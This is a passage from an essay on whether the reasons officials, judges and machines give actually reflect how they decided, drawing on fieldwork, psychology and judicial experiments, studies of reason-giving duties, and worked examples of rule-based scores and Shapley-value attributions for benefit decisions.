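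The figures do not prove dishonesty either. A strict caseworker may sincerely believe that two night attacks a year are few, and say so in the letter to Parent A. That letter satisfies the Danish rule that reasons must be truthful. But it omits the caseworker's threshold, meaning how much illness it takes to persuade them, which decides the result in a close case. Caseworkers rarely see enough of their colleagues' files to know whether their own threshold is unusual. For an applicant refused near the line, a true counterfactual explanation would be that another caseworker would have approved the application.

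The statistics therefore show that the causal explanation is incomplete, but not whether the reasons given in the letter were the real ones. Researchers have had to go into the offices to find that out.

### Deciding and writing in the office

The usual starting point is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. His "street-level bureaucrats" are teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. They have wide discretion, too many cases and too little time, and their agencies often set them conflicting goals. They cope by developing routines for sorting people into types, rationing their attention and saving their effort for cases where they expect it to do some good. Lipsky argued that these routines together are in effect the policy the public receives. An official who refuses a claim will cite the statute,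 but a routine may have determined how closely they read the file.

For *Asylum Matters*, Affolter (2021) observed officials who decide asylum claims at Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration and studied their files. The same few words, such as "plausible", "logical" and "realistic", kept turning up in their assessments of applicants' credibility. The head of one unit, who checks decisions before they go out, told Affolter that she might ask a newcomer what such a word meant, but would let it stand from an experienced employee because she could imagine what that person had in mind.

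As the manager's answer shows, a colleague who shares an official's sense of what a credible story is like can learn something fairly definite from "not plausible", but an applicant learns little beyond the result. Affolter argues that officials acquire this shared sense through training and daily practice, and that it accounts for much of the regularity in their decisions. *Refugee Roulette* is about nearly the reverse question, how officials' decisions differ, but both patterns can exist in one organisation if each unit develops its own habits.

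Liodden's *Who is a refugee?* (2021) examines how Norwegian asylum officials became convinced of an outcome when both the evidence and the legal rules left room for doubt. In interviews, caseworkers said they relied heavily on comparison with earlier cases. One sometimes took a pile of claims from the same country and picked out the clear refusals before turning to the rest. She said this was efficient and gave her a gut feeling that let her see the outcome much faster. Another said the law contained nothing she could use in a decision, because it only required her to grant asylum to those who deserved it. Caseworkers also had notes on how the office usually treated claims from each country, but some thought certain units applied them more strictly than others.

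Comparing cases promotes equal treatment, which these caseworkers valued partly because they almost never learned whether a decision had been right. It also makes one person's result depend on the caseworker's other files. A moderate risk can look slight to someone who has spent the week on severe ones. The sociologist Robert Emerson described this kind of effect in 1983, and it could just as easily occur in a municipal office. If Parent A's caseworker had just read a file about a child on a ventilator, asthma might have seemed minor, and the caseworker probably wouldn't have thought to mention the other child when giving reasons.

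In many offices, officials also seem to reach a conclusion well before the decision is written. A superior in Austria's asylum office told a new caseworker that she should know roughly how a case would end when she picked up the file. American disability judges often decide a case and then send instructions to a staff member, who drafts the decision from a standard template for the judge to edit and sign.

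Stated reasons can be accurate even if the official reached the conclusion before writing them. A doctor may recognise measles at a glance and then list the symptoms. The list is accurate if those symptoms prompted the diagnosis, but a reader who has only the list cannot tell them from symptoms the doctor looked for afterwards. Writing may also sometimes affect the conclusion, since some asylum judges let time pass, or start writing, as a way of working with an intuition. Whether a duty to write changes outcomes is a separate empirical question.

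Officials also write with reviewers in mind. A Swiss decision has to satisfy the head of unit and may go to the Federal Administrative Court on appeal. Affolter describes the asylum interview as producing the facts on file from which officials later build the decision. An official who expects an appeal has a strong incentive to choose the ground that is hardest to attack. If a caseworker distrusted an applicant's manner, and the interview record also contained two inconsistent dates, it would be safer to cite the dates. Stock phrases are attractive too, because caseworkers know that reviewers have accepted them before.

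Officials exercise much of their discretion before they start writing their reasons. *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments* (Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen, 2025) uses extensive fieldwork in Nav, Norway's welfare agency, to examine how caseworkers use discretion when they gather and interpret information about someone's needs. A caseworker who never calls the school has no record of absences to weigh. The letter to Parent A could then report every consideration accurately without showing that one more call might have changed the assessment.

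Fieldwork cannot show how often any of this happens. The researchers worked in offices that agreed to let them in, and people may take more care when somebody is watching. Asylum casework is also unusual, since applicants often have no documents to support their stories, whereas Parent A's municipality has hospital records. Interviews can show how caseworkers decide only to the extent that caseworkers know this themselves.

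### Do people know what influenced them?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that the reasons people give often do not show how they decided. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for reasons, no shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by picking a cause that sounds plausible, much as an outside observer would, rather than by inspecting their own minds. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation a confabulation.

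A weakness of the experiment is that no single shopper could have seen the effect of position, which appears only when somebody adds up the choices of many shoppers. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) proposed that shoppers may have looked at the pairs in turn and favoured the latest one when they could find no difference. Position would then have affected their choices indirectly, and they would have been less mistaken in citing quality than it seemed.

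Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem by altering the choice. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some rounds the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. Many who missed a switch gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong photograph, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had picked wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness.

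Choosing between faces or stockings is very different from deciding a sick child's case. A later experiment by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) came somewhat closer because it concerned moral principles. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements, then secretly reversed the wording of two. When the participants read their answers back, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

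These experiments show that people can give fluent and apparently sincere reasons for a choice they did not make, but not that people usually misreport their reasons for choices they did make. A caseworker has training, notes and more at stake, which should all make their account more reliable. The results are most worrying for reasons given after the fact, including those that German courts accept. An official who reads the refusal months later, knows the outcome and has to defend it could sincerely "remember" considerations they never had. Only notes from the time could settle whether the official had considered them.

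### What judges leave out of their reasons

Judges have more practice at giving reasons than almost anyone. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) found in experiments, as earlier studies had, that legally irrelevant facts influenced the decisions of serving Chinese judges. In justifying the results, some judges interpreted a legal standard or concept to suit the outcome, or adjusted whether a rule applied. Others found or denied that one event had caused another or that someone could have foreseen it, or drew different conclusions from the same facts.

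Each of these moves is a normal part of legal reasoning, so a court reviewing a single opinion would probably see nothing wrong. A caseworker who disliked Parent A could make the same moves, by reading "serious" narrowly or doubting that the night attacks really prevented work the next day. The letter would still be legally sufficient, and perhaps persuasive. It is hard to tell from the experiments whether a judge is hiding a motive or has come to believe the argument, but an applicant would be misinformed either way.

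Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, studied the influence of precedent on judges in China. Following precedent is respectable, but China's Supreme People's Court does not let judges cite earlier decisions as the basis of a judgment, apart from a small number of officially selected cases. In surveys, most Chinese judges have said that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their work.

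The researchers adapted an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and gave 48 judges from Zhejiang province 50 minutes to decide it on a computer that recorded what they read. A senior officer had supplied an army that committed war crimes, and the judges had to decide whether he could be guilty of aiding those crimes if he had not specifically directed his help at them. Each judge received one of three precedents at random. Two were only loosely relevant, one favouring each side. The third was almost identical to the appeal and had ended in an acquittal.

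Thirty-two of the 38 judges with a loosely relevant precedent upheld the conviction, compared with only four of the ten with the closely matching precedent. On average, the judges spent 13 per cent of their time on the precedent and 4 per cent on the statute. Yet only 14 of the 48 mentioned the precedent in their written reasons, six of them to reject it. The precedent's effect on the result was about as large among the 34 who never mentioned it.

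Liu and colleagues compare their results with a parallel experiment on American judges, which found the opposite pattern. The precedent had no detectable effect on the Americans' decisions, but they generally discussed it in their reasons and often claimed to follow it. In both experiments, the judges' written reasons reflected professional convention more than what had influenced their decisions. Chinese judges left out an influence that their legal system disapproves of, while American judges cited precedent, as their system expects.

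The Chinese result rests on few judges, with only ten in the group that matters most. It weakens, but does not disappear, if one excludes seven judges whose reasons ignored the applicable law or the agreed facts. The judges were also working anonymously on unfamiliar foreign law. Their silence about the precedent is poor evidence of confabulation, because they may have known that it had persuaded them and left it out to follow the rules on citation. Caseworkers may likewise know that a manager's instruction or an internal target influenced them, but have learned not to mention it in a letter.

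These studies cannot be used to estimate how many real refusals rest on a ground other than the one stated, but they are evidence against the assumption that the reasons people give normally reflect how they decided. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* blames that assumption for unrealistic demands on machines. Researchers found these influences by giving different people similar cases, or the same case with one thing changed, rather than by reading letters more closely. A municipality that assigns claims by rotation already has much of what it needs to repeat French and Song's analysis on its own caseworkers, and it could do so without asking them to explain their decisions.

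## Does having to give reasons change what officials decide?

A duty to give reasons can be worth having even if the letters are incomplete. Suppose the caseworker on Parent A's file leans towards refusal, starts to explain why the child's illness is not "serious", and can't write an explanation that fits the hospital's notes. Parent A then gets the money, and researchers have no refusal letter to study. American judges say that an opinion sometimes "won't write". Since the legal realists of the early twentieth century, sceptics have replied that the decision comes first and that a trained lawyer can find reasons for nearly anything.

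Having to give reasons could change a decision in three ways. Writing the reasons might make the official think harder. Expecting somebody to read them, and perhaps overturn the decision, might make the official more careful. And a reason given to one applicant might commit the authority when the next one applies. A private note would be enough for the first effect, but the second requires a reader with some power, and the third requires reasons that later applicants or caseworkers can find.

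### Writing before deciding

The cleanest experiment tested whether it matters when judges write their reasons. In *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, Liu (2016) gave judges from the Chinese province of Zhejiang an invented case about a poor man who hit another man with his motorcycle while rushing his wife to hospital to give birth. The injured man spent 56 days in hospital and lost a large amount of income. The law required the driver to compensate him in full, which was more than the driver could easily afford. Every judge gave a ruling and written reasons on separate web pages, but some wrote the reasons first and others gave the ruling first.

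Twenty-four of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons before ruling (65 per cent) ordered full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 who ruled first (32 per cent). Their average award was also higher, at about 183,000 yuan against 138,000. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap between groups of this size, and both groups did the same work, so little besides the order could explain it. The judges who ruled first were more confident that they were right (69 per cent against 56), and may have persuaded themselves while defending their rulings.

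The rule required full compensation, but some readers will prefer the judges who took pity on the driver. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) separate the question of bias from the question of whether having to give reasons makes judges less willing to depart from a rule when it conflicts with fairness. In the motorcycle case it apparently did. But thinking more slowly does not always make people more likely to follow the rule. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on judges, describes an experiment in which law students were more likely to apply the law straightforwardly when they were short of time.

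Liu also tested whether writing reduces prejudice. This time 145 judges read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, killing one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or gone too far, and what sentence to impose. About half also learned that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day as a government official, a fact irrelevant to self-defence. Some judges decided straight away, some wrote reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before continuing.

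| Procedure | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Average sentence, bribe not mentioned | Time before deciding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide straight away | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 206 seconds | 72% |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 322 seconds | 64% |
| Wait one minute | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 284 seconds | 66% |

The bribe added about 1.3 years to the average sentence when judges decided straight away, but only about a third of a year when they wrote first. This evidence is weaker than the motorcycle result because each average comes from 20 to 27 judges, and chance would produce a reduction this large more than one time in twenty.

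The published article, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), reports that making judges wait a minute reduced the effect on their sentences about as much as making them write reasons did. This suggests that writing helps mainly by slowing people down. If that is right, a required pause could achieve much the same result with less work than a duty to give reasons. But waiting hardly changed the effect on verdicts. Mentioning the bribe raised the conviction rate by about 15 points among judges who decided straight away and 14 points among those who waited, while the gap disappeared among those who wrote reasons. The groups were too small to settle whether writing does something that waiting does not.

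Writing reasons might simply make judges more lenient, or make them ignore anything unpleasant about a defendant. A second case tested this. A waiter had stolen cash from his colleagues, and some judges learned that he had recently served a prison sentence for theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. The earlier conviction added roughly a year whether judges decided straight away, wrote reasons first or waited. Writing reasons therefore seems to have reduced the influence of the irrelevant fact but not the relevant one.

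In the robbery experiment, however, the judges who wrote first had to set out the arguments for both possible verdicts, whereas an ordinary statement of reasons, such as a refusal letter, defends one outcome. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of writing a note in Parent A's file, listing what counts for and against a serious illness, than about the effect of writing the letter that Parent A eventually receives.

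Part of the benefit may come from putting people in a legal frame of mind. In another of Liu's experiments, some judges had to define a difficult legal term, unrelated to their case, before deciding. Twenty-seven of these 40 judges chose the more deliberate answer, compared with 17 of the 37 who were not asked for a definition. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance.

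A similar two-sided exercise had little effect on judges in Sweden. For *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (2018), Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues sent judges a short questionnaire about an assault witness who had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences. They asked whether the conviction made him less credible, and had some of the judges first write down why it might and why it might not.

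Among the 239 professional judges who replied, 79 per cent of those who wrote reasons considered the conviction irrelevant, compared with 76 per cent of those who did not. None of the 96 who wrote reasons thought it clearly or strongly damaging, but seven of the other 143 did. The researchers estimated an 87 per cent probability that writing reasons had made professional judges give the conviction less weight, which they called weak evidence. For the 372 lay judges, who sit alongside the professionals, the probability was only 38 per cent.

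The professional judges had little bias to remove, since three-quarters gave the conviction no weight without any help. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who was asked for reasons and wrote none, but did not screen the other group this way. The judges who wrote reasons may have been more careful to begin with.

### Reasons for a choice already made

In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), the American psychologist Philip Tetlock had participants read evidence from a criminal case in different orders and judge whether the defendant was guilty. People tend to give too much weight to whatever they read first. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their judgement did not show this tendency, but those who found out only after reading the evidence did. The result counts against Chief Justice Gibbs's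 reasoning in *Osmond*, because expecting to give reasons changed how people judged the evidence.

Knowing in advance that one must give reasons does not always improve a decision. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, reduces bias and when it has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that only a narrow kind reliably helps. They also found more promise in holding people responsible for how they reached a decision than for how it turned out. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects." For accountability to help, he said, people must feel answerable to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and must be under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

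Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a model of why these conditions matter. In the model, people who know what their audience thinks find it easiest to agree. People who do not know, and have not yet committed themselves, have to anticipate objections, so they think about the problem from several sides. People who have already taken a position put their effort into defending it.

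Caseworkers often know their audience well. At the Swiss asylum office that Affolter studied, officials learned which phrases the head of their unit would accept. The psychologists would call this conformity, and it requires little thought. But conformity is sometimes correct. If Ankestyrelsen has already ruled that asthma with frequent night attacks can be serious, a Danish caseworker who simply follows that ruling is applying the law properly, and more original thinking would not help the applicant.

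An experiment on Danish politicians shows that demanding reasons can work badly with people who have a position to defend. Researchers gave 889 city councillors a table showing how many users were satisfied with two providers of care for elderly people. One had a satisfaction rate of 83 per cent and the other 75, but the councillors had to work out the percentages themselves. For some councillors, the table labelled one provider municipal and the other private, a choice long disputed in Danish politics. The researchers had already asked the councillors which sector they favoured.

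Councillors who did not have to justify their answer had an estimated 92 per cent chance of picking the better provider when the figures fully suited their politics and 57 per cent when the figures fully contradicted their politics. Among councillors who knew they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed, the chances were 98 and 44 per cent, so the influence of politics grew from 35 points to 54. Among members of the public, who took the same test, it shrank from 51 points to 34, though that change was only marginally significant.

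In a related experiment about schools, councillors who had to justify their answer spent about a fifth more time looking at the information, so laziness does not explain the harmful effect. They seem to have used the extra time to build a case. The harmful effect appeared in councillors with at least five years in office but not in those elected the year before, which suggests that the longer-serving councillors had learned the habit on the job.

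Like politicians with a party line, some caseworkers have a position to defend, such as a manager's instruction to be strict about section 87 or their own earlier refusal to the same parent. A caseworker asked to reconsider their own decision is in a situation where Tetlock and colleagues expected people to defend what they had already decided. This is a reason to have someone else handle complaints.

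Decision-makers may lose the benefit of writing reasons altogether if someone else writes them. Liu's 2018 article also studied judges who decided a case and delegated the writing, as many judges do to law clerks, and found that delegation reinforced their bias. An official who knows that a colleague or an AI system will find the arguments has less need to check whether any exist. American disability judges run the same risk when they leave the drafting to staff. A competent drafter can use the techniques that Liu and Li identified to rationalise a biased decision, without the decision-maker ever having to face its weak points.

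### Reasons that somebody will check

Review gives officials a motive to find good reasons before they decide, but only if the reader matters to them. In Liu's experiment on publicity, some judges were told that law students would read and discuss their decisions anonymously. Sixteen of these 25 judges ordered full compensation, almost the same proportion as in the group that was not told this (18 of 29). Anonymous discussion by students could not harm a judge's career or overturn a ruling. In a different experiment that Engel describes, the possibility of appeal made decisions more accurate. Participants apparently disliked both being wrong and being seen to be wrong.

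The best evidence on working officials comes from American government contracts. Stiglitz (2021), in *Empty Reasons?*, studied a programme that reserves federal contracts for small businesses owned by disadvantaged people. Officials could award these contracts without inviting competing bids or explaining why. From March 2011, they had to publish a justification for any contract over $20 million awarded this way, but smaller contracts remained exempt.

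The threshold let Stiglitz separate the effect of the new duty from other changes. Suppose the share of large contracts awarded without competition had fallen from 80 to 40 per cent, while the share of small ones fell from 80 to 75. This would suggest that five points of the 40-point fall would have happened anyway and that the duty caused the other 35. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Applying it to the real contracts, Stiglitz estimated that the duty reduced awards without competition by about 35 percentage points. Comparing contracts just above and just below $20 million gave a larger estimate, close to 50 points.

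The larger estimate is less reliable. *Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz 2025), the published version, found that sophisticated businesses had arranged to be on the side of the threshold where the duty did not apply. If an agency and a company price a contract at $19.9 million to escape the duty, contracts on the two sides of the threshold are no longer comparable. The evasion also shows that people found the duty burdensome enough to avoid. The main finding, that the duty substantially increased competition, still held.

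It is less clear that the officials thought harder. They had to give reasons only when they awarded a contract without competition, so they could avoid that work by inviting bids. The duty discouraged such awards partly by making them more work. This served the law's purpose, and would have done so even if no official had reconsidered the merits of a contract.

Danish law creates a similar imbalance, because a full approval needs no reasons. A caseworker with forty files can save time by approving Parent A's claim. In a borderline case, this may protect against careless refusals. It could also lead to approvals that the law does not support, which nobody would complain about. The imbalance disappears if the refusal letter consists of standard paragraphs that take thirty seconds to insert.

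The American duty had other drawbacks. Agencies awarded fewer large contracts under the programme. Firms connected to Native American tribes became less likely to win them, while firms near Washington became more likely to. Stiglitz suggests that the change may have favoured businesses with access to lawyers and other specialists in writing justifications. Parents with professional help could gain a similar advantage if a municipality began to approve the claims that were hardest to refuse in writing.

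### Reasons that bind later cases

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. If the municipality refuses Parent A because two night attacks a year are too few to make asthma serious, it implies that two are too few for other children. It can still decide the next case differently, but it has to find a difference between the two. A caseworker who foresees this might choose the reason more carefully, or use a vague phrase like "an overall assessment", which commits the municipality to almost nothing.

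Experiments have tested only half of this idea, which is whether earlier decisions influence later judges. They do not show whether judges decide differently because they know that others will follow them. Even the first half has mixed support. *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn 2016), the American parallel to the Chinese experiment, did not detect an influence of precedent, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. But the precedent was weak, and the study tested only 32 federal judges, too few to rule out a modest influence.

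Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021), in *Precedents and Chinese Judges*, add that the Chinese judges, whom precedent did influence, typically read the earlier cases before the statutes. In another experiment in China, a decision from a court of the same rank substantially changed how judges interpreted a vague legal standard, but did not lead them to impose shorter sentences. "Serious" is also a vague standard, so a well-reasoned letter could plausibly influence the next caseworker who reads it.

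That caseworker has to be able to find it. The Norwegian asylum officials in *Who is a refugee?* compared new claims with old ones, but mostly by outcome. Refusal letters about a child's health are confidential, and an applicant cannot quote a letter that somebody else received. Reasons therefore commit an authority only if an appeals board or court publishes them, or if an office keeps an anonymised collection of its own. For example, the tribunal rulings against Robodebt were not published, and their reasons did little to commit the authority.

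### What happens after remand

Courts have long sent decisions back for better reasons, and several researchers have tracked what the authorities did next. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found in *To the Chevron Station* (1990) that American challengers obtained major changes in the agency's position after about 40 per cent of remands. In Australia, Robin Creyke and John McMillan reported in 2004 that about 60 per cent of people who won a judicial review against the federal government eventually got a favourable decision. For England and Wales, Varda Bondy, Lucinda Platt and Maurice Sunkin found in *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review* (2015) that winning usually brought claimants some tangible benefit, and that authorities did not routinely repeat the same decision.

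Winning in court therefore has some value, but these figures do not measure what reasons contribute. Courts also send decisions back because an official misread a statute or refused to hear someone, and correcting such errors can change the result regardless of how well the authority explains itself. Even a remand for inadequate reasons changes several things at once.

The two caseworkers from the previous section each decided 200 similar claims. The strict one approved 80 and the generous one approved 120. Suppose a court sends back 100 of the strict caseworker's refusals because the letters did not explain them properly, and the generous caseworker reconsiders them and approves 40. Those 40 decisions could have changed because a more generous person made them, rather than because that person had to write proper reasons.

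Having to give reasons may have changed none of the decisions. If the generous caseworker approves every claim that the strict one would, plus another 40 in every 200, those 40 come from the strict caseworker's 120 refusals. A third of the refusals, or about 33 of the 100, would therefore become approvals if the generous caseworker decided them instead. If another seven parents have sent in new hospital statements that settle the matter, that accounts for all 40 approvals among the 100.

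To isolate the effect of having to give reasons, the municipality would need a comparison group of another 100 refusals by the strict caseworker. The same colleague would reopen them after the same delay and could consider new evidence, but would not have to explain the result. If 40 of these families also succeeded, the duty to give reasons made no difference. If only 28 did, the duty raised the approval rate by 12 percentage points. None of the three remand studies had a comparison group like this.

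The 60 refusals that survive do not show that the duty is useless, either. A strict caseworker who fears a remand may approve some doubtful claims at the start, and those cases never reach a court. If the duty worked perfectly in this way, only sound refusals would remain, and almost none would change after remand. A low rate of change can therefore mean that the duty works very well or that it does not work at all.

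Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus found in *A Study of Social Security Disability Litigation in the Federal Courts* (2016) that US federal district courts sent back nearly half of the refusals of disability benefits that claimants challenged. Often the administrative law judge had not properly explained a step in the decision, such as why a treating doctor's opinion deserved little weight. The share sent back ranged from around a fifth in some districts to more than two-thirds in others, although the agency applies the same national rules everywhere.

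A claimant whose case returns to the agency is also older by then, and perhaps sicker. The agency's rules become more favourable to many applicants at 50 and again at 55, so some people qualify on remand because the litigation took years. Differences between districts could help researchers estimate the effect of a remand, if similar claimants lived under strict and lenient courts. But that estimate would combine the effect of the duty to explain with the effects of everything else a remand brings, including the delay, the new evidence and the second hearing.

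### Appeals decided without reasons

One way to learn how giving reasons affects decisions is to look at what happens when an authority stops giving them. The US Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, hears appeals from immigration judges. Regulations that the department expanded in 2002 let a single Board member affirm a judge's decision without an opinion. In those cases, the Board adopted the result but not necessarily the judge's reasons, and the immigrant received a short standard text.

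A 2003 study by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney for the American Bar Association found that the Board had ruled for immigrants in about one in four appeals before the changes and about one in ten afterwards. John Palmer, Stephen Yale-Loehr and Elizabeth Cronin calculated in 2005 that the share of Board decisions challenged in the federal courts had risen from about 5 per cent to about 25 per cent. Some of the work that the Board saved by not explaining its decisions had moved to federal judges.

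The fall in successful appeals fits the theory that having to give reasons makes decision-makers careful. Board members could easily affirm a decision with a standard text, but they still had to explain overturning one. The Danish arrangement is the reverse, since refusing takes more writing than approving.

But the 2002 regulations also made decisions by one member, rather than three, the norm, reduced the size of the Board, limited its power to find facts for itself and set deadlines to clear a large backlog. Any of these changes could have reduced the success rate. Stiglitz mentions the Board's rules as an example of a change in the duty to give reasons, but prefers the contracts because they allow a clean comparison between decisions with and without the duty.

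In February 2026, the Justice Department tried to go further with an interim rule that would have had the Board dismiss most appeals without considering their merits unless a majority of its permanent members voted to hear them. A federal judge in Washington set aside the rule's main provisions in March. The rule would have removed the decision on the merits along with the reasons, so its effects would have been even weaker evidence of what reasons contribute.

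### How much difference does the duty make?

The effect of having to give reasons varies widely. Writing reasons before ruling changed the decision of about one judge in three in the motorcycle case, where the law was fairly clear but sympathy favored the opposite result. The contracting duty had an effect of similar size, but officials could avoid writing reasons by choosing the other option. The effect was close to zero among Swedish judges, who were barely biased, and harmful among experienced Danish politicians. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on caseworkers writing ordinary refusal letters.

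Most claims are easy, so the effect across all of a caseworker's decisions must be much smaller than in the cases researchers choose for their difficulty. Suppose that one claim in five is close enough for the caseworker's approach to matter, as in the example of the two caseworkers. If writing the reasons first changed a third of those, it would change about 7 per cent of all decisions, or roughly 27 families a year in a municipality with 400 claims. A more realistic guess is lower, because the experiments compared the best timing with the worst, and caseworkers already know when they open a file that a refusal will need reasons.

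The evidence suggests that reasons are most likely to affect a decision if the person who decides also writes them, does so before settling on a result, and has to consider the case for the other side. It also helps if the reader can overturn the decision and the writer cannot easily predict the reader's verdict. Many offices meet few of these conditions, because their caseworkers form a view early, fill in a template and send it to a manager whose preferences they know. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a book on how psychology could improve the work of intelligence agencies, recommends testing new forms of accountability in controlled field trials, because even well-meant ones can do harm.

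A municipality could run such a trial cheaply. Its case-management software could require a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers to enter the main arguments for and against a claim before recording a decision, which is essentially what Liu's web pages did. The other half would work as before. After a year, the municipality could compare how often the two groups approved claims and how often Ankestyrelsen overturned their refusals. Some caseworkers would no doubt decide first and fill in the arguments afterwards, as they may do now, and the trial would measure the effect of the requirement with that habit included.

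## Do the explanations a machine gives show how it decided?

Writing reasons can change a caseworker's decision if the caseworker writes them before deciding. Most machine explanations can't change the decision, because separate software calculates them after the model has produced its output. They can still be valuable if they correctly describe what the model did, which depends largely on the method. A readable rule is the decision procedure itself. Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations are calculations about a model that may be too complicated to read, and a language model's written reasoning is text that the model generates along with its answer.

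### Rules and scores that people can read

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) classes benefits platforms run by Florida, Texas and California as hand-coded, meaning that people wrote the rules. Such a program can explain a refusal by listing the conditions it checked and the one the applicant failed. If the list comes from the program's log, it is faithful, because the decision consisted only of those checks. It is also a legal explanation if each condition matches the statute. A list copied from the program's specification is less reliable because the code may differ from the specification, as Spain's Supreme Court recognised in the BOSCO case.

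A points score is nearly as transparent. Suppose the municipality awards three points for each night attack in the hospital's notes and one for each day's absence from school, and approves claims with at least 20 points. Parent A's daughter has had two attacks and six absences, so her score is 2 × 3 + 6 = 12. The municipality can state exactly why the claim failed, and that three more attacks would have raised the score to 21. But the municipality cannot derive the three points from the Child's Act, which requires a "serious" illness and mentions no points. If engineers fitted the points to old cases, the true reason for these values is that they best reproduced caseworkers' past decisions. The *Typology* warns that predictive accuracy is not a public authority's goal in itself, and that officials risk giving statistical output too much weight.

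*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes a readable network for benefit claims, in which four statutory conditions lead to a conclusion about eligibility. A reader can follow how the evidence on each condition affected the result, and this is the reasoning the system used rather than an explanation constructed afterwards. But whoever chooses the conditions and the links between them is deciding what counts as eligibility, so the choice needs proper legal authority. In *A decision-support system applied to Law*, Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reasons with legal rules and produces a justification for its result. They also set out what should happen when the reasoning reaches no satisfactory conclusion, which would be common with a word like "serious".

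### Two systems with the same attribution

Large neural networks have no such rules to list, so engineers often use feature attribution. The best-known version uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. The software starts from a baseline, such as a person with none of the facts in question, and adds the claimant's real facts one at a time, repeating the process for every possible order. A fact's share is the average change in the output when the software adds that fact.

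In symbols, v(S) is the output for someone who has only the facts in the set S. With n facts in total, the Shapley value of fact A is the sum, over every set S that leaves A out, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! × [v(S with A) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of facts in S, 3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The fraction is the weight given to each set in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024).

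Suppose two systems look for benefit fraud. Fact A is a bank deposit the claimant did not report, and fact B is an address another claimant also uses. One system flags claimants only if both facts are present, and the other flags them if either is. Each system outputs 1 when it flags a claimant.

| Facts present | Flag only if both | Flag if either |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
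| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

A claimant with both facts gets a flag from both systems. With two facts, the weights are 0! × 1! ÷ 2! = ½ for adding A first and 1! × 0! ÷ 2! = ½ for adding it second. The share of fact A is therefore:

- flag only if both: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½
- flag if either: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The same calculation gives fact B one half in each system, so a letter stating that the deposit and the address each contributed 50 per cent would be correct for both.

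Now suppose the claimant proves that the deposit was a bank error. In the system that requires both facts, the output drops from 1 to 0 and the claimant is cleared. In the other system it stays at 1, because the shared address is enough. Someone who can dispute only one fact should choose the one that is easier to disprove if they face the first system, but this would not help them in the second, where they would have to disprove both. They cannot tell from the letter which system was used. Many readers would also take "50 per cent" to mean that disproving the deposit removes half the suspicion, which is true of neither system.

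Averaging hides whether each fact is necessary but not sufficient for the flag, because both are needed, or sufficient but not necessary, because either will do. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) shows that a Shapley value measures how much a fact adds, on average, to the sufficiency of a random set of other facts, and recommends reporting necessary and sufficient factors directly. It also quotes the complaint that there is no standard procedure for turning Shapley values into a statement about how a model behaves.

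*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exactly calculated Shapley values can give credit to a fact that is irrelevant to the prediction and none to a fact that is relevant. In practice, the software usually has to estimate the values, because 30 facts have more than a billion combinations.

An attribution can also describe the model in general rather than the decision in question. Górski gives the example of a credit model in which income carries half the weight overall, although credit history decided a particular application. Parent A would need the figures for this claim. Organisations can also make an after-the-fact explanation that hides a factor. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt and Raidl, 2022) considers this a serious risk because people mostly ask for explanations when their interests conflict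 with the provider's.

### What would have to change

Software produces a counterfactual explanation by altering the input until the output changes and reporting the smallest alteration that works. The explanation is faithful in a narrow sense, because the model does give different answers for the real file and the altered one.

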